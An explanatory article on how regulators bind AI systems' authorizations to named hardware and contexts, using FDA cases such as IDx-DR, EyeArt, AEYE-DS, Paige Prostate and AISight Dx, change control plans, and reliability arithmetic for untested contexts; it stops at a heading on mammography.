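# Binding an AI system's authorization to specific hardware and a deployment context

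## What it means to authorize an AI system for a named context

Context binding means authorizing an AI system only for named circumstances, such as a particular piece of equipment, a type of user, or a place in a workflow. An early and unusually clear example is IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes can do to the retina. On April 11, 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the program for health care providers to use in detecting "more than mild" retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The authorization covers one retinal camera: "IDx-DR is indicated for use with the Topcon NW400." The FDA published a summary of the decision, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, an entry in an online library of device records, contains the full text.

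### One patient's visit

For example, a patient with diabetes might come to a primary care clinic for a routine appointment. A staff member, who needs no background in eye care, takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. The staff member then uses a program called the IDx-DR Client, on a computer connected to the camera, to select the four images and send them over the internet to a server in a secure data center.

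Software on the server checks whether the images are good enough to analyze. If they are not, the client displays feedback and the operator tries again, if necessary after giving the patient drops to widen the pupils. A patient whose images remain unreadable even after the drops should see an eye specialist, because the cause may be a cataract or retinopathy that threatens sight. If the images are good enough, the doctor receives either a finding of more than mild retinopathy, with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional, or a negative result, with an instruction to screen again in 12 months. Retinal Physician, a trade publication, reported that IDx-DR was the first device authorized to make a screening decision that no clinician has to check against the images.

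### The trial

IDx, the company behind the program, tested this whole sequence, not just the algorithm. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. All were 22 or older, with no visual symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. For part of the study, IDx sought out people with high blood sugar to find enough serious cases. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received one four-hour training session.

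After IDx-DR produced its result, a professional photographer took a fuller set of images with a different Topcon camera. Three readers at a specialist center graded those images without seeing IDx-DR's output, and their majority vote was the reference standard. A person counted as having more than mild disease if their disease was at level 35 or above on a standard severity scale, or if they had swelling of the macula.

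| Measure | Result | Count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (diseased people whom IDx-DR flagged) | 87.4% | 173 of 198 | 81.9% to 92.9% |
| Specificity (healthy people whom IDx-DR passed) | 89.5% | 556 of 621 | 86.9% to 93.1% |
| Positive results that were correct | 72.7% | 173 of 238 | |
| Negative results that were correct | 95.7% | 556 of 581 | |

Both main results exceeded the trial's thresholds of 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, although the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85.0%. The results exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures, either because the reading center had no usable grade for them or because IDx-DR gave no result. (FDA's summary splits the 73 into 40 and 33 in one passage and into 35 and 38 in another.) If all 35 people without a grade were assumed to have the disease, sensitivity would be 80.7%.

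In a smaller study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two NW400 cameras, and IDx-DR gave the same answer every time for 23 of the 24. This is good evidence that one NW400 can replace another, but it provides no evidence about other camera models.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the main trial in a journal article, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, and their affiliations include IDx, the system's maker. Even a trial by the maker is more evidence than most products of this kind have. Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorization through December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial.

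### Terms of US device law

In the United States, software is a medical device when its maker intends it to treat, diagnose, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, according to FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019. Because the test depends on the maker's purpose, the same code can be a medical device when one company offers it but not when another does. The intended use is the purpose for which the maker offers the product. The indications for use also specify the patients and conditions and, for IDx-DR, the camera.

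"Authorization" covers both 510(k) clearance and De Novo classification. In 510(k) clearance, the usual route to market, FDA finds a new device "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called its predicate. IDx-DR had no predicate, so it went through De Novo classification. In that process, FDA decides whether its general rules for devices, together with special controls for the new type of device, give "reasonable assurance" that the product is safe and works as intended, the standard FDA applied in an order on a glucose monitor. A successful request creates a new device type. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted that IDx-DR would serve as the predicate for later products of its type.

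A locked algorithm gives the same output every time it receives the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, so the same photograph might produce a different answer after an update. FDA's regulation for IDx-DR's device type uses the term "an adaptive algorithm", which is misleading if read in this sense. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D*, from April 2019, Gottlieb named IDx-DR and described the AI devices on the market as generally locked. The company has since changed IDx-DR in numbered versions that it submitted to FDA. A maker can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, a list of later changes that FDA authorizes along with the device.

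### The model, the product and the use

"FDA-approved AI" is ambiguous because approval could apply to the model, the product or the use. The model is the trained algorithm, which in IDx-DR turns photographs into a finding. The product is the model plus everything the maker supplies with it: the client, the server software, the image-quality check, the training program and the instructions. The use is what a clinic does with the product, including the choice of patients, operators and camera, and the decision that follows a result.

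FDA authorizes a product for a use, rather than a model on its own. In a paper on generative AI, FDA applies the term "GenAI-enabled device" to a device in which a generative model is integral to the output or function, so FDA is still regulating the device. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product, cleared in September 2026, that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. DeepHealth built it on a foundation model, a broadly trained model that can be used in many different products. The clearance covers the chest X-ray product, so a second medical device built on the same foundation model would need its own authorization.

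Each of the three can change while the others stay the same. According to Innolitics' 2021 *IDx-DR* entry, the manufacturer moved the step-by-step instructions from a printed guide to the client's screen in a version that FDA cleared that June, without changing the authorized use. A year later the manufacturer replaced the algorithm that judges image quality, again keeping the same indication and camera. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that in a retest on data from 850 participants in the original trial, sensitivity was 87.69%, compared with 87.37% before, while the share of people who received a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%.

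The use of a product can also change without any change to its code, as when a clinic connects a different camera. In its 2019 paper, FDA treated support for scanners from additional manufacturers as a change of input that leaves the intended use intact. An authorization therefore has to address the sensor and the intended use separately, and IDx-DR's specifies both.

### Legal, contractual and technical binding

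A limit on context can take three forms, which differ in what happens when somebody ignores it.

In IDx-DR's authorization, the legal wording is the sentence that names the NW400 camera. The company may market the program for that camera, but marketing it for another would go beyond what FDA authorized.

The maker passes the limit on to customers through labeling and contracts. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics and the program LumineticsCore, but the current US label, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, still allows only the NW400 camera and instructs users not to submit images from any other. In 2018, the matching instruction excluded only images that did not come from a digital fundus camera (a camera for the back of the eye), though a separate line limited the program to the NW400. A sales contract or license can include the same restriction, and the maker can then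 treat a violation like any other breach of contract.

A technical restriction stops the system from running outside its context. The software might reject files from an unrecognized camera, or a server might release the model only after attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about the software running on it.

IDx-DR clearly has the first two forms, but evidence of the third is missing. The 2018 summary on Innolitics describes a check on image quality but not on the make of the camera, and a client that runs on any Windows computer. According to the Innolitics record, the company's 2022 application adds that the analysis needs only the images. Based on these descriptions, the system could return a result for a sharp, well-framed photograph from another maker's camera, even though the indication would make that use unauthorized.

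*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. Staff photographed them with either the NW400 or a Zeiss Visucam 500 and sent the images to IDx-DR. This broke no US rule, because the US authorization does not apply in Germany. The program used there also sorted patients into four grades of disease, so it differed from the American product. The study still shows that a limit in a US indication is not built into the software.

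Staff could not obtain an image from 40% of the 47 patients for whom they used the Zeiss camera, compared with 10.5% of all patients. The camera may not explain the whole difference, because Hunfeld and colleagues compared one factor at a time and failure rates also varied between nurses. One nurse failed to get an image from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%. These failures occurred before the software had an image to analyze.

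Most of the German patients were examined with the authorized camera model, yet IDx-DR returned a diagnosis for only 63.4% of the whole group, compared with about 96% of the people with a reference grade in the US trial. The German team used no pupil-dilating drops and allowed no second attempt once the software had rejected an image. In the US trial, 23.6% of participants needed drops and about 35% needed at least one retry. This difference in workflow probably explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it, because the German patients were also hospital inpatients, many with advanced disease. An indication that names only the camera leaves the workflow unspecified.

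### Why general-purpose models are harder to bind

A general-purpose model is one that its maker offers for an open range of tasks. Such models are foundation models. FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines foundation models as models trained on large, typically unlabeled datasets and applicable across a wide range of contexts, including those they "were not specifically developed and trained for".

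IDx-DR takes four color photographs with a 45-degree field of view and returns one of three outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient image quality. A trial can count how often each output is right. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text, and often images, documents and the output of other software, so there is no single sensor to specify in its authorization.

The maker of a general-purpose AI system cannot write an indication for every use in advance, because users set the task in the request itself and many uses are unknown until then. The answers are also open-ended, so a single pair of figures for sensitivity and specificity cannot summarize how accurate they are. Behavior also depends on the deployed configuration, which includes the model version, instructions, tools, data sources, host settings and interface, so two companies using the same model can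 end up with systems that behave quite differently.

DeepHealth's chest X-ray product points to one way around the difficulty, which is to build a narrow product on the broad model and seek authorization only for that product. This suits a company that wants to sell a detector, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty for the underlying model, which other customers may be using for other purposes at the same time.

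Anyone who drafts or judges a context limit faces three questions. Does binding a system to a context make its performance more predictable, or does it only narrow what the maker may claim? What context could be named for a general-purpose model, which has no fixed input or task? And when somebody uses or markets a system outside its named context, who finds out, and what can they do about it?

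## What an authorization names and which changes it allows

Every authorization has a scope statement, the text that sets its limits. In US device law this is mainly the indications for use, with further detail in the labeling. A full scope statement covers the task, the patients, the user, the sensor, the file format, the host, the display, the place in the workflow, and any exclusions. Most authorizations omit some of these, and the customer may choose them freely. For example, IDx-DR's indication specifies a camera but no monitor.

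### Filling in the fields

FDA legally requires most of this list for one type of device, software that helps pathologists read digital slides. FDA created this device type on September 21, 2021, when it authorized a product called Paige Prostate through the De Novo route. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces FDA's decision summary and the accompanying rules. The maker's label must state the type of specimen, the inputs and outputs, the intended users, and the scanners and viewing software that the product needs. It must also state that the software is an adjunct, meaning that it supplements the pathologist's full examination.

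Four US products show how makers fill the fields. Like IDx-DR, EyeArt (Eyenuk) and AEYE-DS (AEYE Health) detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. FDA (2023) cleared version 2.2.0 of EyeArt for three cameras, and FDA (2024) cleared AEYE-DS for a tabletop camera and a handheld one. Paige Prostate marks the spot on a scanned prostate biopsy that is most likely to be cancer. AISight Dx (PathAI) is a viewer that displays scanned slides to a pathologist, who makes the diagnosis. It contains no cleared diagnostic algorithm, but FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for it lists the surrounding equipment in unusual detail.

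| Field | EyeArt 2.2.0 | AEYE-DS | Paige Prostate | AISight Dx 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect more than mild and vision-threatening retinopathy | Detect more than mild retinopathy | Mark one suspicious location on a slide | Display and manage slides for primary diagnosis |
| Patients or specimens | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Prostate needle biopsies in paraffin, with the standard stain | Surgical tissue in paraffin |
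| User | Health care providers | Health care providers | Pathologists | Pathologists |
| Sensor | Canon CR-2 AF, Canon CR-2 Plus AF, Topcon NW400 | Topcon NW400, Optomed Aurora (handheld) | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner | Leica Aperio GT 450 DX, Hamamatsu NanoZoomer S360MD |
| Input or file format | Two images per eye, 45-degree field, at least 1.69 megapixels | One image per eye, or optionally two with the Topcon | Whole slide images | SVS or DICOM files (Leica), NDPI files (Hamamatsu) |
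| Host | Computer attached to the camera, remote server | Computer attached to the camera, remote server | None in the indication | 4 GB of memory, 25 Mbps connection, Chrome or Edge 111.0 or later |
| Display | None | None | Paige FullFocus viewing software | Five monitor models |
| Place in workflow | Screening | Screening | After the pathologist's first review | Primary diagnosis, with a microscope where necessary |
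| Exclusions | People with a retinopathy diagnosis | People with a retinopathy diagnosis | Use as the primary diagnosis | Frozen sections, loose-cell samples, blood-disease samples not in paraffin |

Only some of these entries appear in the indication, so a hospital that reads only the indication will miss the others. EyeArt's indication names the cameras, but the minimum resolution is in the device description. The memory and bandwidth that AISight Dx requires are in a table of system requirements.

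The entries also differ in how specific they are. AISight Dx's entries list exact scanner models but allow browsers at "version 111.0 or later", which includes versions that did not exist when PathAI ran its tests. That is probably unavoidable, because browsers update every few weeks. Exact model numbers can cause problems too. FDA's summary lists one of the monitors as the JVC Kenwood JD-C24BN01A in some places and as the JD-C240BN01A in another, so a buyer who follows the list literally has to find out which number is correct.

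An authorization that lists components also covers combinations that nobody has tested as a whole. AISight Dx has three pairings of scanner and file format, five monitors and two browsers, which makes 30 configurations. PathAI ran clinical studies on two of them, both with the same Barco monitor. Authorization of the other 28 relies on bench tests and on the assumption that the parts do not interact. That assumption seems reasonable for a viewer, since a monitor does not alter what the scanner recorded. It would be harder to defend for software whose output depends on several parts at once.

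Paige Prostate has the most specific workflow of the four. The software analyzes each slide in the background as soon as the scanner produces the image, but the pathologist must examine the whole slide and reach a view before switching on the result. If the pathologist saw no cancer, or deferred the decision, and the software has marked a region, the pathologist is prompted to look again, starting there. In the clinical study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, and their average sensitivity was 7.3 percentage points higher with the software than without it (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). A hospital that displayed the mark from the start would be following a different procedure, in which pathologists might search the rest of the slide less carefully.

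A similar product has a narrower use. According to Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™*, it checks only prostate cases that a pathologist has already called benign. It uses the same Philips scanner, but has its own interface instead of Paige's viewer.

A scope statement can name a different sensor from the one that produced the training data. Paige trained its algorithm on 33,543 slide images from a Leica scanner, but the authorization names only the Philips scanner because the company used that one for its main accuracy study.

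### What the retinal rules require

IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS all fall under the same regulation, 21 CFR 886.1100. The version in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, current to August 2026, does not require an indication to name a camera. Its special controls are mostly about evidence:

- The maker must document how the characteristics of the camera are likely to affect performance, and set minimum specifications.
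- Clinical testing must take place under the expected conditions of use and report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals.
- Clinical data must measure how much the output varies "due to both the user and the image acquisition device used."
- The maker must supply a training program and test its effect on users.
- The maker must write a protocol describing how large a change in technical specifications could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

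The regulation does not specify how many cameras a maker must test or how much variation is too much, so FDA decides both for each product. Naming the camera is the simple way to settle this, because the authorization then covers only what the maker measured.

The requirement to measure variation from both user and camera is harder to meet than it looks. AEYE Health had three novice operators photograph 21 people with two Aurora cameras. Each operator used both cameras, so the company could separate the effect of the operator from that of the camera. The results agreed in 124 of 125 pairs when the same operator repeated an examination, in 60 of 62 pairs when the camera changed, and in 39 of 41 comparisons across all three operators.

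Eyenuk gave each of its three operators a different Topcon NW400, so a disagreement could have come from either the operator or the camera. Paige's study had the same limitation because each of its three Philips scanners had a different operator. All 35 cancer slides were classified correctly on every scanner, but only 30 of the 36 benign slides were. FDA accepted Eyenuk's evidence and also authorized Paige Prostate. A regulator who needs to know whether to restrict the operators or the equipment should ask for a crossed design, in which every operator uses every device.

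The protocol on technical changes requires the company to decide in advance what counts as a significant change. A company might specify that any reduction in image resolution below a stated value requires new clinical testing. It is easier to make that decision honestly before a customer is waiting for the new version. However, the labeling does not have to include the protocol, so customers will not normally see which changes count as significant.

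### Two studies that added a camera

Eyenuk and AEYE Health each applied to FDA to add one camera, and they designed their studies differently.

EyeArt already had clearance for the two Canon models. To add the Topcon NW400, Eyenuk photographed the same people with Canon and Topcon cameras at six sites and analyzed 336 eyes from 171 adults. Sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 95.9% with the Canon cameras and 94.4% with the Topcon. Specificity was 86.4% with the Canon cameras (34 false alarms among 250 healthy eyes) and 91.1% with the Topcon (22 among 248). Nearly all the eyes were the same in both groups, so differences between patients cannot explain the gap. The confidence intervals overlap, however, and some of the gap may be chance.

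AEYE-DS already had clearance for the Topcon NW400 when AEYE Health applied to add the handheld Aurora. The algorithm was identical, but the company still recruited new participants, 317 in one study and 362 in another, and compared the results with its earlier figures for the Topcon.

| AEYE-DS result | Topcon NW400 (earlier study) | Aurora, 317 people | Aurora, 362 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93% | 92% | 93% |
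| Specificity | 91% | 94% | 89% |
| Share of people who received a result | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The two Aurora studies used the same camera, but their specificity differed by five percentage points, so a comparison between separate groups of patients cannot reveal a camera effect of that size. AEYE Health's studies are still good evidence that novices using the handheld camera reach adequate accuracy, which may be enough for an authorization. Eyenuk's design is better for testing whether the camera itself affects accuracy.

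When one field of an authorization changes, others can change too. EyeArt's previous indication covered people with known mild retinopathy and mentioned "both primary care and eye care settings". The 2023 indication excludes anyone diagnosed with retinopathy and no longer mentions settings. Eyenuk's summary describes the new camera as the main difference, so a clinic that checked only the list of cameras could have missed that the indication no longer covered some of its patients.

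AEYE-DS's input requirements also changed with the camera. It requires a field of view of at least 45 degrees with the Topcon and at least 50 by 40 degrees with the Aurora, and it allows a second photograph of each eye only with the Topcon. A drafter who only adds a model name to a list may leave the rest of the statement wrong for the new equipment.

### Products, interfaces and operating conditions

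Naming a product is the easiest limit to check. A clinic compares the label on its camera with the authorized list, and the software's maker tests the software on that camera. But each additional model needs its own study and usually its own application. Hospitals with other cameras must buy a listed one or go without the software. Camera makers on the list gain an advantage that may have little to do with quality, and a new camera company has to persuade each software company to run a study. The Topcon NW400 is on the list for IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, which makes it a safe purchase for a clinic and hard for other cameras to compete with. When Topcon stops selling it, clinics buying a camera for any of these systems will have one fewer option, even if nobody amends the authorizations.

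FDA used to authorize an automated insulin system's glucose monitor, insulin pump, and dosing program together as one fixed system. In March 2018, with the Dexcom G6 monitor, it created a category for monitors that can supply readings to other companies' devices. Under the regulation, 21 CFR 862.1355, the maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 87% of readings across the measuring range fall within 20% of the blood glucose value. In the clinical data, no reading may be above 180 mg/dL when the true value is below 70 mg/dL, because a pump acting on that reading could give insulin to someone whose blood sugar is already dangerously low.

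In 2019, the FDA added matching categories for pumps and dosing programs. Under 21 CFR 880.5730, the maker of an interoperable pump must provide secure pairing, keep therapy safe when the connection drops, and have a process for sharing the interface specification with other companies.

Under rules of this kind, the maker of a component tests it once against a demanding standard and does not have to repeat the work for every partner. This helps competition because a new monitor can qualify on its own merits. Patients still cannot combine parts at will, because companies have to build and validate each connection, and they continue to list the monitors that work with their products. The larger burden falls on the regulator, who must know which properties of the signal matter. This is manageable for glucose, because the signal is a number that can be checked against a blood test. No equivalent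 check exists for a retinal photograph. The Canon and Topcon cameras in Eyenuk's study both met the written requirements for resolution and field of view, but specificity differed by almost five points between them. If the difference is real, those requirements omit something that affects the algorithm's performance.

In automated driving, the operational design domain, a term from SAE International's standard J3016, is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. In June 2023, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles permitted Mercedes-Benz to deploy its Drive Pilot system on highways in named parts of the state, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, and heavy rain or fog.

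This suits a product whose maker controls the sensors but not the surroundings. The company can use any road that fits the description without seeking approval for each one, and no equipment supplier gains an advantage. Testing is more open-ended than when the authorization names a specific camera, because the company has to sample the conditions, their combinations, and cases near their limits. The vehicle or the driver also has to recognize those limits during use. That is easy for a speed limit, which can be measured, but deciding whether rain is "heavy" takes judgment.

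These approaches can be combined. AISight Dx's clearance names exact scanners, sets a minimum connection speed, and allows an open range of browser versions. The choice for each field depends mainly on how well the drafter understands what causes performance to vary. If nobody can explain why an algorithm performs differently on two cameras, a specification is likely to admit cameras that do not work with it, so naming the camera model is safer.

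### When a change needs a new 510(k)

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the maker of a cleared device must submit a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in intended use. Because the rule says "could", a change can require a new 510(k) even if the maker doesn't expect it to affect performance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how the rule applies to AI. The rule for the higher-risk devices that go through premarket approval is stricter and covers any change affecting safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

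The manufacturer makes the first judgment about whether a change needs a 510(k). If it decides the change is too small to need one, it records the change in its own quality system and goes ahead.

The AEYE-DS application shows why new equipment can require a submission. The algorithm, patients and intended use stayed the same, but a handheld camera used by a novice could plausibly have reduced accuracy. RegDataLab's *PIB — Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device Class II* lists the original clearance on November 10, 2022, and the clearance with the second camera on April 23, 2024. AEYE Health dated its application January 8, 2024, about three and a half months before FDA's decision. The two clinical studies required additional time.

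In December 2022 Congress gave predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) an explicit legal basis in section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A device maker needs no new submission for a change consistent with a plan that FDA has approved or cleared. A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, the modification protocol sets out the tests and pass criteria for each change, and the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

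### AISight Dx's plan, step by step

FDA cleared PathAI's AISight Dx in June 2025 together with a plan for adding equipment. Under the plan, a new scanner or monitor must have its own FDA clearance before PathAI runs the tests for that kind of component.

| Addition | What PathAI must do |
|---|---|
| Scanner, with its original file format | Clinical comparison, plus tests of on-screen measurement and loading speed |
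| Further file format from a scanner | Pixel comparison, or a clinical study if that fails |
| Monitor | Integration test with the complete system, including scanner and viewer |
| Web browser | Pixel comparison and tests of loading speed |

If the component passes, PathAI updates the labeling, and users can start working with it. FDA does not review the addition first.

The public description of the plan gives no pass mark for a future scanner's clinical comparison, but PathAI's original studies indicate what such a comparison involves. For each of the two scanners, three pathologists at one site read 258 cases under a microscope and on screen. Other pathologists, who did not know which reading was which, judged whether each result differed from the hospital's original diagnosis enough to change the patient's care. FDA calls such a difference a major discordance.

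| Scanner | Major discordance, microscope | Major discordance, AISight Dx | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica, SVS format | 9.50% (72 of 758) | 9.23% (70 of 758) | -0.26 points (-2.71 to 2.52) |
| Hamamatsu, NDPI format | 9.58% (73 of 762) | 8.40% (64 of 762) | -1.18 points (-3.49 to 1.16) |

A scanner passed if the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was no higher than 4 percentage points. This is a noninferiority test, so passing means that the data rule out a loss larger than the margin, not that the screen is as good as the microscope. The margin is generous, since the rate of serious disagreements under the microscope was about 9.5% and another 4 points would raise it by roughly two-fifths. Both scanners did considerably better than the margin required.

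The clearance covers all organs, but the studies were too small to judge performance on individual ones. With the Leica scanner, pathologists had 14 major discordances in 42 bladder readings on screen and 10 under the microscope. With the Hamamatsu, they had 9 on screen and 11 under the microscope, so the difference with the Leica may well have been due to chance.

A new file format needs much less work. PathAI takes matching screenshots from the new format and an accepted one and compares their colors pixel by pixel. It measures the differences in CIEDE2000 units, a standard measure of how different two colors look to a person. About one unit is often treated as the smallest difference people notice. The format passes if at least 95% of the pixels differ by less than 3 units.

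PathAI used this test to qualify Leica's DICOM format against the SVS format from the same scanner. It scanned 30 slides, chose three regions on each, and captured every region at two magnifications, giving 180 pairs of images. The largest result was zero, which is a convincing pass for DICOM but doesn't show how a format that scored 2.9 would look to a pathologist.

Someone using this test for another product would need to tighten it in two places. It lets up to 5% of pixels differ by any amount, and on a slide with a very small tumor, those pixels could be the ones that matter. The plan also refers to the 95th percentile "across all required screenshot image pairs", while PathAI calculated it for each pair. If a company pooled all the pixels, many good pairs could mask a bad one. The unit is also based on human vision, but a diagnostic algorithm's output may change because of differences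 that a pathologist cannot see. A plan for a product like Paige Prostate would therefore have to compare the model's outputs as well as the images.

In August 2025, two months after the clearance, PathAI added two Roche scanners. The company had probably started the clinical comparison before FDA's decision, because the plan requires one for a new scanner and the original studies included a gap of at least two weeks between rounds of reading. The plan saves the time a new application would take, but the maker still has to do the study.

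FDA wrote the indication so that it would not need amending. It covers equipment cleared for use with AISight Dx and other cleared equipment that PathAI has assessed under the plan. The drawback is that nobody can tell from FDA's document alone which scanners are covered today, so a hospital has to check the current labeling.

### FDA's current rules on change plans

FDA first issued final guidance on PCCPs for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a submission.

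Under the 2024 text, if the plan lists a change and the maker has followed the protocol, the maker documents the change and proceeds. If the maker departed from the protocol for a listed change, for example because the new version missed its pass mark, a new submission is likely to be necessary. A change that is not in the plan falls under the ordinary rule. Changing the plan itself also requires FDA's authorization.

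FDA recommends that the labeling state that a plan exists, what has changed under it, how the device now performs, and how users will learn of later changes. Under section 515C, a competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a version that FDA never examined could become the benchmark for the next device.

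According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, a plan should not include new patient populations, responses to safety problems or recalls, or changes that may need new clinical data, with some exceptions for in vitro diagnostics. AISight Dx is an in vitro diagnostic, which probably explains why its plan can include clinical studies. FDA may not accept a plan to add cameras to a retinal product on the same terms, because Eyenuk and AEYE Health both needed new clinical data to add cameras.

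FDA has also proposed extending the idea beyond AI to all medical devices. The proposed policy, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, was still a draft in May 2026, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists finishing it as a priority. *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, by the law firm King & Spalding, quotes the draft as recommending "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated." AISight Dx's plan includes few kinds of modification but states no limit on the number of scanners that could qualify.

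In June 2026, FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) created 21 CFR 892.2055, a device type defined as software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images and has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The order puts into regulation a February 2023 decision on Caption Health's software for measuring ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat.

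The special controls for this type address equipment more explicitly than the retinal rules do. The maker must test enough cases to estimate performance, with confidence intervals, for important subgroups, including groups defined by how the images were acquired. The labeling must describe the compatible imaging hardware and imaging protocols in detail. It must also disclose the plan, describe the changes made so far and the evidence for them, and include a version history. A hospital can use this labeling to find out what it is running, which it could not do from the AISight Dx indication alone.

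Regulators elsewhere are taking a similar approach. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published principles for change plans in medical software on August 6, 2026. The forum requires changes made under a plan to stay within the software's original intended use, and it expects most revisions of the plan itself to need fresh authorization. Under the intended-use limit, a plan could add a scanner to a product that looks for prostate cancer, but the maker would need a new authorization to use the product on breast tissue.

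## Whether a fixed context makes performance more predictable

Naming cameras, scanners and software versions in an authorization costs makers and hospitals money, so it matters whether doing so makes a system's behavior easier to predict. The argument that it does comes from software reliability theory, in which a measured failure rate holds only for the mix of cases it was measured on. Engineers call this mix the operational profile. It lists the kinds of case a system will meet in use and the probability of each.

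### What a clean test result covers

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the theory to language models but starts with a formula for ordinary software. In simplified form, it is:

failure rate = sum, over all kinds of case, of (share of use × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose a retinal detector fails on 0.1% of sharp photographs and 5% of dim ones. In a clinic where 10% of the photographs are dim, it will fail 0.59% of the time. If 30% are dim, the same software will fail 1.57% of the time. The detector therefore has no overall failure rate apart from a particular use.

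A test therefore has to sample cases as they will occur in the clinic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states the strict condition that each test case must have the same probability of being drawn as of occurring in real operation. A collection of deliberately difficult images is good for finding faults, but its error rate is not the rate to expect in a clinic.

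Suppose a company tests a system on 3,000 independent cases from its intended context and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That probability is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%.

Suppose also that 2% of real use comes from a context that the company never tested, such as another camera. The 3,000 cases provide no information about that camera. In the worst case, the system fails on it every time:

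0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

The bound is now 21 times as high, although 98% of the use is unchanged. Further testing with the original camera would barely lower it, because the second term alone contributes 2 percentage points. The company can either test the new camera or use a context limit to exclude it.

Assuming total failure is pessimistic. If the company had good reason to believe that the system fails on at most 10% of cases from the new camera, the combined bound would be about 0.3%. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) provides a method for calculating a bound when the test profile differs from the operational one, so a mismatched test still has some value.

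The 0.1% figure also depends on whether the cases are independent and the reference standard is correct. Ten photographs from each of 300 patients contain less information than one photograph from each of 3,000 patients.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish which features of a context matter. Some, such as a clinic's wallpaper, clearly don't belong in an authorization. Experiments are needed to determine whether others do, such as the make of a camera or the version of a program.

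### How a machine can double the alarms without changing the ranking

Most imaging detectors give each case a score and flag the case if its score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often summarize accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so if a new machine raises every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same but the detector flags more cases.

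Suppose the scores of healthy people are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system flags anyone who scores above 1.75. It flags 4% of healthy people. A new machine then raises every score by 0.35, perhaps because its images have more contrast. The threshold is now only 1.40 standard deviations above their average, and the system flags 8% of them.

The table adds diseased people, whose scores on the old machine have a mean of 3 and the same spread.

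| | Old machine, threshold 1.75 | New machine, threshold 1.75 | New machine, threshold 2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people flagged | 4.0% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Diseased people flagged | 89.4% | 94.5% | 89.4% |
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

If 10 of 1,000 people have the disease, using the new machine with the old threshold leads to further tests for about 40 more healthy people and detects an average of 0.5 more cases. Raising the threshold by 0.35 reverses both changes.

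This is a simple form of acquisition shift, a change in the input data caused by the equipment rather than the patients. Real shifts can also change the order of the scores, for example when a new machine blurs small lesions. Moving the threshold then recovers only part of the lost performance.

### Evidence from mammography

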